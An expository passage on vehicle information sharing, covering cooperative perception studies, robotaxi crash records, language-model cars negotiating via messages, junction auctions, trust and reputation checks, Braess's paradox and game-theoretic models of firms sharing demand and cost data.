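If k is 3, the relative speed is 10 m/s and the distance is 10 m, then P is 0.3. If P stays at 0.3 for half a second, the RTL is 150 milliseconds. Wang and colleagues call anything below 50 milliseconds low risk and anything above 200 high risk. They chose the weights by judgement and tuning, not by fitting them to crash records, so halving RTL would not necessarily halve crashes.

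The RTL values were calculated from traffic recorded in two datasets, SIND and the Waymo Open Dataset. SIND covers junctions in Tianjin, Changchun, Chongqing and Xi'an, with 12,000 frames from each, or 20 minutes at ten frames a second. The Waymo data covers a T-junction, a merging lane, an ordinary road and a road with several forks, with only 200 frames each. It had too few pedestrians and cyclists to analyse, so the results for those four sites cover only vehicles.

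The researchers then gave simulated radios to a random share of the vehicles. The table shows the average RTL of the worst-off tenth of road users, as a percentage of its value without sharing. The last column shows the percentage that would remain if sharing followed the square law for pairs of equipped vehicles.

| Penetration rate | Risk remaining across 12 cases | Square law |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85–93% | 94% |
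| 50% | 65–82% | 75% |
| 75% | 35–64% | 44% |
| 90% | 16–42% | 19% |
| 100% | 0–25% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that sharing brings substantial benefits only when 75–90% of vehicles are equipped for it, or more in dense traffic such as Changchun's. This is surprising at first, because any equipped vehicle with a clear view could report the hidden cyclist, so sharing should become useful with fewer equipped vehicles than the square law suggests.

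The choice of measure probably explains part of it. RTL counts only the most dangerous driver who can't see the cyclist. If three drivers can't see her and two receive a warning, her RTL may not change. At 75% penetration, the chance that all three have radios is only 42%. Average risk across all drivers would probably fall at lower penetration.

The 25% that remains at full penetration comes from the merging lane, where some vehicles were hidden from all the other vehicles. Since every vehicle had a radio, ordinary status messages giving its own position could remove much of this risk, but the study modelled only the sharing of what vehicles see.

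### A receiver in every car

Wang and colleagues propose that equipped vehicles broadcast what they see to all vehicles, including those that cannot send anything back. A robotaxi that saw the woman in front of the truck could then warn an ordinary driver through a display. In all three high-risk cases they examined, this broadcast reduced risk more with 25% of vehicles equipped than the usual scheme did with 75%.

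They also compared the schemes for vehicles at the Tianjin junction. Here unequipped vehicles have a 120° forward view, and equipped ones have a 360° view. The figures are average RTL for the worst-off tenth, in milliseconds.

| Penetration rate | Equipped vehicles share only with each other | Everyone can receive |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 124 | 124 |
| 25% | 104 | 18 |
| 50% | 59 | 4 |
| 75% | 43 | 0.3 |

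The broadcast scheme at 25% penetration still beat the usual scheme at 75% in each of nine variations of the weights, safety margin and prediction time. But much of the advantage comes from putting a receiver in every car. Penetration in the broadcast scheme is the share of vehicles that can send, while every vehicle can receive. In the usual scheme at 75%, a quarter of vehicles receive nothing.

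Once every vehicle can receive warnings, only one of the vehicles that see a hazard needs to be able to send one. If three vehicles can see a pedestrian and each has a 25% chance of being able to report her, there is a 58% chance that at least one can. With five vehicles, the chance is 76%.

The result also assumes that messages arrive instantly and remove the risk as soon as they reach a vehicle. In practice, a driver has to notice the warning, understand where the danger is and brake. With the 0.75-second reaction time used in the braking simulation, a car at 50 km/h travels about 10 m before the driver responds. Wang and colleagues leave communication delays and display design to future work.

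A receiver would cost less than a transmitter and a full set of sensors, but somebody would still have to fit one to every existing car. The scheme also gives drivers less reason to pay for a transmitter, because they would get warnings without one. It mostly benefits pedestrians and owners who have not paid for the sensors.

### An estimate of collisions prevented

Liao and colleagues estimated how much cooperative perception could reduce collisions at a single junction with traffic lights. They started with 20,000 vehicles a day and a historical rate of 1.5 collisions per million vehicles, which gives 10.95 collisions a year with human drivers. They assumed that automated vehicles would halve this to 5.48. Adding cooperative perception would reduce it to 2.67 in their estimate.

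Nobody measured the last reduction on a road. The researchers inferred it from how much the roadside data had improved the safety-weighted detection score:

collisions prevented = 0.8 × (√5.48 / 5) × 7.5 = 2.81

The 7.5 is the improvement in the score for a car with a camera and a lidar. The 5 is an assumed spread in scores between detection systems, and √5.48 is the spread expected by chance in yearly collisions. The 0.8 is an assumed correlation between better detection and fewer collisions. Earlier simulations found correlations of 0.81 and 0.93, but they used different detection scores. A correlation between systems also doesn't establish that improving one system's score will prevent a given number of crashes.

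The use of chance variation is a more serious problem, because it makes the estimated share of collisions prevented depend on the length of the period counted. The formula gives 51% for one year. Over four years, with the same cars and junction, there would be 21.9 collisions without cooperative perception, and the formula gives 5.6 prevented, or 26%. If automated vehicles left only one collision a year, the formula would give 1.2 prevented, which is more than would occur.

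Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate rests on strong assumptions and call for closed-loop simulations and long-term field studies. The figure of 2.67 deserves very little weight, but the detection results are useful evidence that sharing can help a car detect objects.

### What Waymo's safety record leaves to prevent

If driverless cars are already much safer than human drivers, sharing sensor data may be unnecessary. The best independent evidence that they are safer comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group that insurers fund. The preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024, excluding motorways. Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the human drivers' 4.06.

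According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), companies had to report even tiny scrapes, whereas about half of human drivers' crashes go unreported. To compare the two, the researchers read the company reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have told the police about. That left 64 Waymo crashes in about 50 million miles. The rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco, and Austin had too few miles for a useful comparison. The human rate also includes crashes by drunk and distracted drivers. According to Domonoske's *Are robotaxis finally here?*, many safety experts would rather compare robotaxis with professional drivers or with people driving well.

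Even so, Waymo achieved this strong record with cars built to drive by their own sensors, so sharing isn't necessary for a large improvement over average human driving. The record doesn't show how many of the remaining crashes sharing could prevent.

In 54 of the 64 crashes, the researchers judged that the Waymo was not the main contributor. It was standing still before 28 of them, and in 13 another vehicle hit it from behind. Giving the Waymo a better view would prevent few of these rear-end crashes. Warning the other driver might help, though automatic braking in the other car could do the same without a radio. Waymo's own figures show a similar pattern. Of its 111 crashes with a reported injury, 57 were front-to-rear. That was only 44% below its human benchmark, compared with a 96% reduction at junctions.

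Sharing has a better chance of helping in the 23 crashes in the IIHS study in which vehicles met side-on or at an angle. Earlier warning of an approaching car could let a Waymo slow down even when the other driver was at fault. The study did not record whether anything had blocked the view, so the number of crashes that sharing could have prevented is unknown. The evidence on pedestrians and cyclists is thin, with only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes. Waymo's cyclist crash rate could plausibly have been anywhere from about 60% lower than the human rate to more than three times as high.

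Robotaxis from rival companies could cover each other's blind spots if they exchanged live data. But companies disclose little even about past driving. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because other companies publish few or no mileage figures. American companies must report crashes to the government, but a live exchange between rival fleets would have to be voluntary because NHTSA dropped its proposal to require vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) communication.

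### Cars that talk in English

Sending messages between cars in plain language could remove the need for matching neural networks, and human drivers could understand the messages too. Cui and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with cars controlled by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI language model that was already dated by 2026. Every half second of simulated time, each model received any messages from other cars and a written description of what its own car could see. It then chose an action, such as slowing down or changing lane, and wrote a message.

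Three of the six scenarios required sharing information about hidden traffic, for example when a stopped truck tells a car behind it whether the road ahead is clear for overtaking. The other three required negotiation, such as over who goes first at a motorway merge.

The models learned by "debriefing". After failing to coordinate, they discussed what had gone wrong and proposed a joint strategy. Each then wrote a summary that became part of its instructions for later drives. They had up to 60 practice runs per scenario. The table shows the percentage of cars that crashed in scenarios designed to make accidents likely.

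| Scenario | No messages, no practice | Messages, no practice | Messages and debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking with a hidden view | 93% | 91% | 1% |
| Red light | 93% | 60% | 0% |
| Left turn | 93% | 86% | 7% |
| Negotiated overtaking | 90% | 88% | 3% |
| Motorway merge | 100% | 67% | 7% |
| Motorway exit | 33% | 53% | 18% |

Without practice, the models often left out information the other driver needed, or received a sensible message and then chose the wrong action. At the motorway exit, messages made crashes more common. Debriefing helped partly by simplifying their language. The models had trouble understanding each other's elaborate sentences and settled on short signals such as "hold" and "go".

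The written descriptions were accurate, so these drivers didn't have to recognise anything from camera images or lidar points. It is therefore unfair to compare them with Coopernaut, an earlier system that shares lidar features and crashed in 5–18% of runs in the three hidden-traffic scenarios.

Each decision took about 10 seconds of real time, during which a car at 50 km/h would travel 139 m. The simulator could pause for each decision but real traffic can't, so Cui and colleagues trained a much smaller model to imitate the successful drives. The smaller model took 0.14 to 0.45 seconds per decision on a data-centre graphics processor and crashed in no more than 10% of runs in any scenario. It sometimes drove too cautiously, and it completed only 83% of its trips in the hidden overtaking scenario.

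Each message is under 300 bytes, so it needs very little bandwidth. But 300 bytes is about 50 English words, which take around 20 seconds to say aloud. The shortest messages are 28 bytes and would take about two seconds. Cui and colleagues did not test whether a human driver could follow messages of either length while driving.

They also assumed that the cars would help each other. The training objective was the group's total reward, so even a parked truck with nowhere to go learned to send useful messages to the cars around it.

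## Where vehicles' interests diverge

A parked truck that signals to the cars behind it whether the road ahead is clear gains nothing for its own trip, though its owner pays for the radio, sensors and computing. Crash warnings and shared sensor data work best when every vehicle takes part and sends accurate data. But a self-interested owner may prefer to receive data without sending any, or to exaggerate how urgently their car needs to get through a junction. Even accurate information can make drivers worse off if it sends them all down the same road.

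### Receiving without sending

Suppose five cars with different owners approach a busy junction. Sending sensor data costs a car 1 cent and is worth half a cent to each of the other four. If all five send, each car receives data worth 2 cents and spends 1, so it gains 1 cent. A car that stops sending while the others continue still receives the same data and gains 2 cents. Economists call this free-riding, which means benefiting from a shared resource without contributing to it. Each car does better by not sending, whatever the others do, so in the only Nash equilibrium nobody sends and nobody gains.

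The payoffs have the same order as in the two sellers' pricing game. However, pedestrians are in more danger when cars stop sending data, whereas customers pay less when sellers undercut each other.

A car that already has sensors and a radio gives up very little by sending a list of detected objects, because the list takes far less bandwidth than raw lidar data. Free-riding is therefore mostly a problem for sharing raw data and for buying the equipment.

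The problem is also smaller for large fleets, because part of what each car gives away goes to the owner's other cars. A company that owned four of the five cars would have all four send, since each cent one car spent would bring the other three 1.5 cents.

### Why companies withhold crash data

Companies could also share records of crashes and near-crashes to help each other avoid similar accidents, but they rarely do. To find out why, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *My Precious Crash Data*, interviewed twelve people in 2023 who worked with such data, each at a different organisation. Half worked for carmakers or their suppliers and half for specialists in automated driving, including one at a university.

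All of them saw benefits in sharing data. One complained that many self-driving cars in the San Francisco Bay Area "just collect the same data over and over". Yet none reported using outside crash or near-crash data to design vehicles, and most were unwilling to release their own.

Their main worry was that the data would reveal how their companies design cars. The participants described four things that a rival or a court could learn from it:

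- **What the company counts as dangerous.** One team used a person lying on the ground as a sign that a car had hit a cyclist or motorcyclist. Finding useful signs like this takes work, and a rival could copy them.
- **How its systems work.** The format and labels of the data give clues about the sensors, the machine-learning models and even unreleased prototypes.
- **Where its cars fail.** Engineers collect extra examples of situations that their models handle badly, so the collection itself shows the weaknesses.
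- **Who may be liable.** Recordings can show drivers breaking the law or looking at their phones.

The data is also expensive to prepare. One participant's company employed 600 to 700 people in the United States to label it. Participants therefore saw safety knowledge as private property that gave their companies an advantage, even though they accepted that road safety is a public good.

Sandhaus and colleagues conclude that privacy is not the main obstacle. Most participants already blurred the faces of people in the street, and the researchers suspect that companies sometimes use privacy as an excuse.

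Twelve interviews can reveal reasons for secrecy but not how common each one is. The researchers found participants through personal contacts, and people who agree to discuss secretive work may be more open than their colleagues. Most participants were engineers and researchers, who may not decide what their company releases. Still, the participants' explanation fits the incentives. If a company publishes a crash record, its rivals' cars become safer and compete better with its own. The people those cars would otherwise have hit gain the most, but they are not the company's customers.

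Companies could get around this problem by sharing the situation that caused a crash but not the recording. *Why companies don't share AV crash data* (Kelley, 2025), an article from Cornell, reports the research team's suggestion that companies contribute "exam questions", such as a pedestrian coming from one side and a car from the other. A regulator could build these into a virtual city that every company's software has to drive through. Companies would have a reason to contribute, because each would want the exam to include situations its own cars already handle well.

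For the same reason, companies would probably withhold situations their own cars fail to handle. The exam could still be useful, since one company may have solved a problem that another hasn't, but it would miss dangers that no company has solved.

Some participants preferred federated learning, in which each company trains a shared model on its own recordings and passes on only the changes to the model. This protects the recordings, but rivals still benefit from whatever the model learns.

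### Paying for good data

Payment can give a car a reason to share data. *Secured and Cooperative Publish/Subscribe Scheme in Autonomous Vehicular Networks* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2023) describes a scheme called SPAD for cars travelling together. The cars that want data first decide how much to pay for it, and the car that has the data then chooses how good a version to send. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds.

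A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. Let q be the quality of the data, from 0 to 1. Producing it costs the sender 2q² cents, and it is worth 4q cents to the receivers together. If they pay p cents per unit of quality, the sender's profit is

pq − 2q²

which is highest when q = p/4. With no payment, the sender provides nothing. The receivers can work this out in advance, so they choose p to maximise what they have left:

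(4 − p) × p/4

The best choice is p = 2. The sender then provides quality of 0.5 and earns 0.5 cents, and the receivers gain 1 cent. Everyone is better off than without a payment, but full quality would raise the joint gain from 1.5 cents to 2. The receivers don't pay for full quality because the higher price would cost them more than the extra quality is worth.

Real cars lack information about each other's costs, so in SPAD both sides learn by trial and error what to pay and what to send. In simulations, the scheme produced better data and higher payoffs than the alternatives that Wang, Su and colleagues tested.

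SPAD suits cars that stay together on the same route, since they have time to learn. Unfamiliar cars that meet in a city have too little time. *TruPercept* (Hurl, Cohen and colleagues, 2019) simulated city traffic in which two vehicles stayed near each other for only about 15 seconds on average.

A more basic difficulty is that people pay for data only if they would otherwise go without it. If a car's owner has not paid for warnings, withholding one about a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck punishes the pedestrian as well as the owner. Payment therefore makes more sense for extras such as detailed raw data than for basic warnings.

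### Messages that cost nothing

A car usually gains by reporting its position truthfully, because another car may hit it if the report is wrong, and other vehicles can often check the report with their own sensors. It has more reason to exaggerate its urgency, since most passengers would like to go first and sensors can't measure how late someone is for work.

In game theory, "cheap talk" means messages that can be sent without effort or penalty and cannot be checked. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) how much such messages can convey when sender and receiver want somewhat different things.

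Suppose a computer manages a junction and is designed to give each car a priority equal to its true urgency. Urgency ranges from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. Each car is designed to seek a priority 10 points higher than its urgency. If the computer took exact reports of urgency at face value, every car would add 10 points to its report. If the computer subtracted 10 points to compensate, every car would add 20.

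A vaguer message can give cars a reason to report honestly. Cars with an urgency below 30 report "low" and the others report "high". The computer gives each group its average urgency as a priority, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". A car with an urgency of 20 does best with a priority of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it honestly reports "low". A car with an urgency of 50 does best with 60, so it honestly reports "high". A car with an urgency of exactly 30 does best with 40, halfway between the two, so either report serves it equally well.

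In this example, cars can honestly report at most two levels of urgency. If the interests were closer, the reports could be more detailed. If every car wanted a priority at least 25 points above its urgency, the messages would give the computer no information. The same is true if every car wants the highest priority it can get, which is probably more realistic at a busy junction.

### Selling the right to go first

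Messages become more credible when exaggerating costs money. Suppose cars A, B and C value going first at 5, 3 and 1 cents. Each sends a secret bid to the computer at the junction. The highest bidder goes first and pays the second-highest bid.

If all three bid honestly, A wins, pays 3 and gains 2. A would still pay 3 if it bid 4, because B's bid sets the price, and A would lose its place if it bid less than 3. B could win only by bidding more than 5, and would then pay 5 for a place worth 3 to it. C would lose even more by outbidding A. No car gains by misreporting its value, so the auction is incentive-compatible.

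If the winner paid its own bid instead, A would want to bid just over 3, but it would have to guess B's bid. If it guessed too low, B would go first even though A values going first more.

The second-price rule assumes each car has a different owner. Suppose one fleet owns both A and B. If both bid honestly, the fleet gains 5 − 3 = 2 cents. If it withdraws B's bid, the second-highest bid is C's, so A pays only 1 cent and the fleet gains 4. The cars still cross in the best order, but the auction operator receives 2 cents less. If the operator spends the money on roads or returns it to drivers, other people lose.

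The lower price may be fair. *Game Theoretic Application to Intersection Management* (2023), a literature review, describes a more general rule called the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges each player for the cost it imposes on the others. When the three cars have separate owners, A's going first costs B 3 cents, so A pays 3. If the fleet counts as one player, it bears the cost of B's delay itself and owes only the 1 cent that C loses. However, an independent owner would pay 3 cents for the same place in the queue, which gives owners a reason to join large fleets.

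### What published auctions leave open

According to *Online Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Traffic Intersection Auctions* (2020), many proposed junction auctions are not incentive-compatible because the winner pays its own bid. A 2018 proposal makes truthful bidding the best strategy, but only within a single auction.

That is a serious limit, because a car that loses may have to bid again while new cars keep arriving. Suppose each round of waiting costs B 3 cents. If B expects to lose the next round too, going now saves it 6 cents, so it may bid 6. Its best bid now depends on its guess about future traffic, so the bid no longer reveals the cost of one round's delay. The literature review reports a later mechanism that can discourage misreporting in changing traffic, but notes comparatively little research on junctions where cars don't know each other's costs.

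Auctions also favour people with more money. A rich passenger who is slightly late for lunch may bid 5 cents, while a cleaner who could lose a day's pay bids 3. Both bids honestly reflect what each person is willing to pay, but that depends on wealth as well as need.

The objection is stronger for the system in *Legal and ethical implications of applications based on agreement technologies* (2024). Its junction manager sets a minimum price that rises with demand and has no upper limit, and cars must bid more than this minimum to take part. The manager is meant to spread traffic more evenly, but it also makes a profit, and someone who cannot afford the minimum cannot compete.

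One alternative replaces money with a currency called karma. A car that wants to go first pays karma to the cars that give way, and they can spend it on a later trip. A rich owner cannot buy more. Karma works less well for someone whose trips are nearly always urgent, such as a carer who visits several patients a day. A fleet could also gain an advantage if the rules let it move karma between its cars.

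According to the 2020 comparison, researchers have seldom tried to optimise fairness and junction capacity together. Another gap is that pedestrians waiting to cross have no bid in the three-car auction, so the rules would have to reserve time for them.

### Checking what other vehicles report

Claims about the physical world are easier to check than claims about urgency. A false report of an obstacle could make a car brake unnecessarily, whether the sender lied or had a faulty sensor. Engineers have developed several defences, each of which misses some false reports.

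A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. It lets the receiver confirm that a message came from a registered vehicle and that nobody changed it. But a registered vehicle can also sign a false message. Wang, Su and colleagues point out that cryptography therefore protects poorly against false messages from insiders, including unintentional ones from cars with broken sensors.

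A receiver can also compare a report with what its own sensors detect. In TruPercept, each car that receives a report scores it from 0 to 1 according to how well it matches the car's own detections. The system then calculates a weighted average:

trust in the report = Σ(visibility × score) / Σ(visibility)

Visibility measures how well each car can see the reported object, from 0 to 1. Suppose three cars check a report of a pedestrian. One has a clear view and is 90% confident that she is there. Another has a visibility of 0.5 and finds nobody. The third cannot see the place at all. Trust in the report is

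(1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0) / (1 + 0.5) = 0.6

The third car rightly has no influence, because failing to see a hidden pedestrian is not evidence that she isn't there. But if all three views were blocked, the formula would give no answer. Cross-checking is therefore weakest for objects that only the sender can see, which is also where shared data is most valuable.

TruPercept can still reject some reports of objects that no car has detected. If a car's laser pulses pass through the reported position and hit something behind it, the space is probably empty. Hurl and colleagues found that their system improved a standard detection score by up to 5 points, though they tested it on scenes from a video game.

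When a vehicle cannot check a message, the sender's past behaviour can help it judge whether to trust the message. *CATS* (Asavisanu, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that vehicles vote on each other's reliability. A car votes for a sender when its own sensors confirm a report, votes against the sender when they contradict it, and doesn't vote when it cannot see the reported object. A central authority collects the votes and can quickly downgrade a vehicle to "untrusted". Other cars then ignore that vehicle's data when driving but keep checking the data, so the vehicle can recover its reputation. A ban requires votes against the vehicle in separate periods, which protects honest owners from being banned over a single mistaken vote.

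In simulated traffic in two cities, this approach let through fewer bad messages than other approaches, by a factor of 230 on average, but it also blocked about 4.2 times as many good ones. Whether that is better overall depends on what the blocked good messages contained, since one could have been a warning about a child.

Reputation cannot expose the first false report from a car with a good record. It is also little help in identifying a car whose reports are inaccurate only when others can't check them. The system also needs a trustworthy central authority, because that authority could link votes to individual vehicles and work out where they had been.

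Owners who want to protect their designs could attach a zero-knowledge proof to each message. Such a proof shows a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. In Hasan, Vassilev and colleagues' *Hermes' Seal* (2026), a regulator or standards body publishes rules for reports, such as a minimum confidence for each detected object. A car then proves that its report follows the rules without disclosing its sensor data or neural network. This would address part of the worry companies expressed in the Cornell interviews about revealing design knowledge.

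Making a proof took 8 milliseconds on a graphics processor, and checking it took 1 millisecond. A car at 50 km/h travels about 12 cm in those 9 milliseconds. The method is fast because it checks only the output of the car's detection software, not every calculation inside it. Proofs for a complete image-recognition network have taken 20 seconds or more. The fast method needs a trusted party to set it up.

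A proof shows that a report follows the published rules, but not that the sensor data was accurate. If a dirty camera causes the software to assign a high probability to a cyclist being on an empty road, the report can still pass.

### When better directions make trips slower

Sharing information can cause harm even when it is accurate and nobody free-rides. A tip about a quiet road becomes less useful as more drivers follow it, unlike a warning about a pedestrian, which stays useful however many drivers hear it.

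Suppose 100 drivers travel from a suburb to a city centre. The northern route crosses a narrow bridge and then follows a wide road. The southern route follows another wide road and then crosses another narrow bridge. Each wide road always takes 25 minutes, and each bridge takes n/5 minutes when n cars use it. The drivers split evenly, so each bridge takes 10 minutes and every trip takes 35.

A navigation app now shows some drivers a one-minute link from the end of the northern bridge to the start of the southern one. The first user gets to the centre in about 21 minutes by crossing both bridges. Even if all 100 drivers used both bridges, the link and one bridge would take 21 minutes, compared with 25 on a wide road. So every driver who knows about the link takes it.

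| Drivers with the app | Trip with the app | Trip without the app |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 35 min |
| 20 | 25 min | 37 min |
| 50 | 31 min | 40 min |
| 80 | 37 min | 43 min |
| 100 | 41 min | – |

A driver without the app always saves time by getting it. But once more than 70 drivers have it, even those with the app travel more slowly than everyone did before it existed. As in the prisoner's dilemma, each driver makes the choice that is best for them, and all of them end up worse off.

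In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) named this effect after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who showed in 1968 that building a new road can slow everyone down. In their version, the paradox occurs when some drivers learn about an existing road and become worse off as a result.

A proof shows that the paradox is impossible in only one class of road network. These networks consist of one or more sections in a row, and within each section every route includes at least one road that no other route uses. The example doesn't meet this condition. If drivers can use the link in both directions, it belongs to two routes, and neither has a road of its own.

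For every other network, some pattern of congestion produces the paradox. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that it is hard to rule out in practice, because few real networks belong to the safe class. The paradox may still be uncommon, since it also requires particular travel times on the roads. The result also assumes that drivers settle into an equilibrium in which nobody can find a faster route. Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020), in *The Effect of Modern Traffic Information on Braess' Paradox*, ask whether drivers who rely on apps and their own experience would reach such an equilibrium.

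Better coordination could make the link useful. The average trip is shortest, at 34.6 minutes, when 20 drivers use the link. Each of them saves 10 minutes compared with the original 35, while each of the other 80 loses 2. If everyone values a minute at 10 cents, the 20 could pay 90 cents each to the others, who would each receive 22.5 cents for a 2-minute delay that costs them 20 cents. Everyone would be slightly better off than before.

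*Incentive-based Decentralized Routing for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles using Information Propagation* (Wang, Peeta and Wang, 2021) describes a scheme in which travellers report how much they value their time, the system assigns routes, and those who gain pay those who give way. These payments cover the compensation, so the scheme needs no outside money. Because travellers might misreport what their time is worth, the researchers worked out conditions under which honest reporting is in their interest on average over many trips.

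The scheme assumes that every vehicle is connected and automated, so all of them can report their preferences and follow the assigned routes. It compensates only travellers. Acemoglu and colleagues mention that route guidance can also increase noise on side streets, and the people who live there take no part in the exchange.

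## When competitors share information

Accurate route information can slow drivers down when it sends them all to the same road. Sharing accurate information can also hurt firms that sell to the same customers. If one firm's software predicts strong demand next month and shares the forecast with a rival, the rival will change its plans, which may help or hurt the first firm.

The effect of sharing information depends on how the firms compete. In quantity (Cournot) competition, each firm decides how much to produce and the market determines the price. In price (Bertrand) competition, each firm sets a price and customers decide how much to buy. Economists have studied both in oligopolies, which are markets with only a few sellers.

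In this example, two firms have no costs. Demand is higher or lower than usual by an amount θ, which averages zero and has variance σ² (the average of θ²). Only firm 1 observes θ. Before it does, it commits either to keep θ secret or to report it truthfully, and firm 2 knows which it chose.

### Competing on quantity

Suppose the firms sell identical goods in quantities q₁ and q₂, at a price of

α + θ − q₁ − q₂

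where α is the usual strength of demand. If firm 1 keeps θ secret, firm 2 has to produce the same amount whatever θ is, and its equilibrium choice is α/3. Firm 1 then does best to produce α/3 + θ/2. The price comes to α/3 + θ/2 as well, so firm 1's profit is (α/3 + θ/2)². On average this is

α²/9 + σ²/4

Firm 2 earns α²/9 on average. If firm 1 shares θ, each firm produces (α + θ)/3 and earns on average

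α²/9 + σ²/9

Sharing therefore lowers firm 1's profit by σ²/4 − σ²/9 = 5σ²/36. The rival gains only σ²/9, so their joint profit falls by σ²/36.

Firm 1 can lose by sharing information about demand with firm 2. Firm 2 produces more when it learns that demand is strong, which lowers the price just when each sale is worth most to firm 1. Firm 2 also produces less when it learns that demand is weak, but firm 1 is selling little then, so it gains less from the higher price than it loses when demand is strong.

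Customers benefit from sharing. Their surplus, the difference between what they were willing to pay and what they paid, is half the square of total output here. The part that depends on σ² rises from σ²/8 to 2σ²/9, because more goods reach the market when customers want them most. Customers gain 7σ²/72, which is more than the firms lose.

### Competing on price

Now suppose the firms sell similar but not identical products, and firm 1's sales are

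α + θ − p₁ + γp₂

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices. Firm 2's sales follow the same formula with the prices swapped. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much business a firm gains when its rival raises its price.

If firm 1 keeps the secret, firm 2 always charges α/(2 − γ). Firm 1 charges θ/2 more than that, and the part of its average profit that depends on σ² is again σ²/4. If it shares, both firms charge (α + θ)/(2 − γ), and this part of each firm's profit becomes

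σ²/(2 − γ)²

With γ = 0.5, this is 0.44σ², so firm 1 gains 0.19σ² by sharing and firm 2 gains 0.44σ². Firm 2 now raises its price when demand is strong, which sends customers to firm 1.

Customers need a separate calculation. The usual model of buyers that produces this demand gives them a surplus of

(q₁² + q₂² + 2γq₁q₂) / (2 − 2γ²)

With γ = 0.5, the part of consumer surplus that depends on σ² falls from 1.63σ² to 0.89σ² when firm 1 shares its information. Customers lose 0.74σ², while the two firms together gain only 0.64σ². Customers lose because firm 2, which would otherwise keep its price the same, now raises it when demand is strong and they most want the product.

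The table gives average profits and customer surplus when α is 12 and θ is equally likely to be 6 or −6, so σ² is 36.

| | Quantity, secret | Quantity, shared | Price, secret | Price, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 | 25 | 20 | 73 | 80 |
| Firm 2 | 16 | 20 | 64 | 80 |
| Customers | 36.5 | 40 | 186.5 | 160 |
| Total | 77.5 | 80 | 323.5 | 320 |

In one of these examples the informed firm wants to share its information and in the other it wants to keep it secret, but both times customers would be better off with the opposite choice. Neither result involves an agreement to raise prices. Competition law may still treat the exchange of information as suspect, as the next section discusses.

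### Which results hold more generally

In *Duopoly Information Equilibrium*, Vives (1984) studied two firms that each have private data about demand. If customers treat the products as substitutes, each firm does best to keep its data secret when they compete on quantity, whatever the other does, and to share it when they compete on price. Both results reverse if the products are complements, such as printers and ink.

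Vives also found that in quantity competition with substitutes, the firms' choice is never best for society as a whole, but in price competition it can be if the products are close enough substitutes. The price example is consistent with this, since the firms gain more from sharing than customers lose when γ is above about 0.83.

The result for quantity competition holds even when no firm has complete information. In *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, Gal-Or (1985) modeled firms that each saw an imperfect signal of demand and chose how much of it to reveal. In the only equilibrium, no firm revealed anything, however closely the firms' signals were related.

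Information about a firm's own costs has the opposite effect. Gal-Or (1986) showed in *Information Transmission* that two firms should share it under quantity competition and conceal it under price competition. The table illustrates this with the same two examples, except that the demand shock is removed and θ is an unexpected change in firm 1's cost per item. It shows the part of firm 1's average profit that depends on σ², again with γ = 0.5 for price competition.

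| What firm 1 knows | Quantity, secret | Quantity, shared | Price, secret | Price, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | 0.25σ² | 0.11σ² | 0.25σ² | 0.44σ² |
| Its own cost | 0.25σ² | 0.44σ² | 0.25σ² | 0.22σ² |

A rival that learns firm 1 has a low cost expects it to produce more or charge less. The rival then produces less if the firms compete on quantity, which leaves more of the market to firm 1, but if they compete on price, it cuts its own price and takes business from firm 1.

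Raith (1996) tried to explain all such results with one model. Currarini and Feri's survey *Information sharing in oligopoly* describes the two effects he identified. Helping rivals understand their own market conditions raises a firm's profit if their choices then move in the same direction as the firm's, as prices tend to, and lowers it if they move in the opposite direction, as quantities tend to. Helping rivals understand the firm's own conditions always raises its profit.

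The "always" is wrong for cost information when firms compete on price, as the last row of the table shows. In the formula that Currarini and Feri give for Raith's model, a firm's cost affects its profit only through the firm's own choice. This leaves out the cost of serving the extra customers a firm gains when a rival raises its price. *On the robustness of concealing cost information in oligopoly* reworked the model and found that firms that set prices and sell differentiated products should conceal their costs, however many firms there are.

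### Sharing only with those who share

A firm that wouldn't give its data away may still be willing to exchange it. Currarini and Feri distinguish between arrangements that give every firm the others' data and arrangements that give data only to firms that contribute their own.

Suppose n firms compete on quantity and each has some data about the same demand. Let r be the effect of another firm's output on a firm's price, divided by the effect of its own output. Identical products have an r of 1, and unrelated ones have an r of 0. In Raith's model, pooling everyone's data raises the firms' profits if

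r < 2/(n + 1)

The limit is 2/3 for two firms and 0.18 for ten. If r is 0.5, two firms both gain from pooling, but each would gain more by receiving the other's data and withholding its own. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and a rule that excludes firms that don't contribute removes it. With identical products, pooling by the whole industry is not profitable even under this rule.

Smaller groups can still form. Currarini and Feri give an example with four firms that sell identical products and have strongly correlated data about demand (above 0.71). Three share their data with each other and exclude the fourth, which would like to join. This lets the three predict what the fourth knows and how much it will produce, without telling it anything.

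There is little evidence on how often real firms behave this way. Currarini and Feri point out that such evidence is hard to collect where sharing is illegal.

### Deciding after seeing the data

Most of this theory assumes that firms commit to a policy on sharing before they see their data. If a firm can decide afterwards whether to share, its silence also conveys information.

In the quantity example, suppose firm 1 can prove what θ is but doesn't have to. If θ is −6 and firm 2 is producing its usual 4 units, firm 1 earns 1 by staying silent. By proving that demand is weak, it makes firm 2 cut its output to 2 and earns 4. If θ is 6, firm 1 earns 49 by staying silent and only 36 by revealing it, so it prefers to stay silent.

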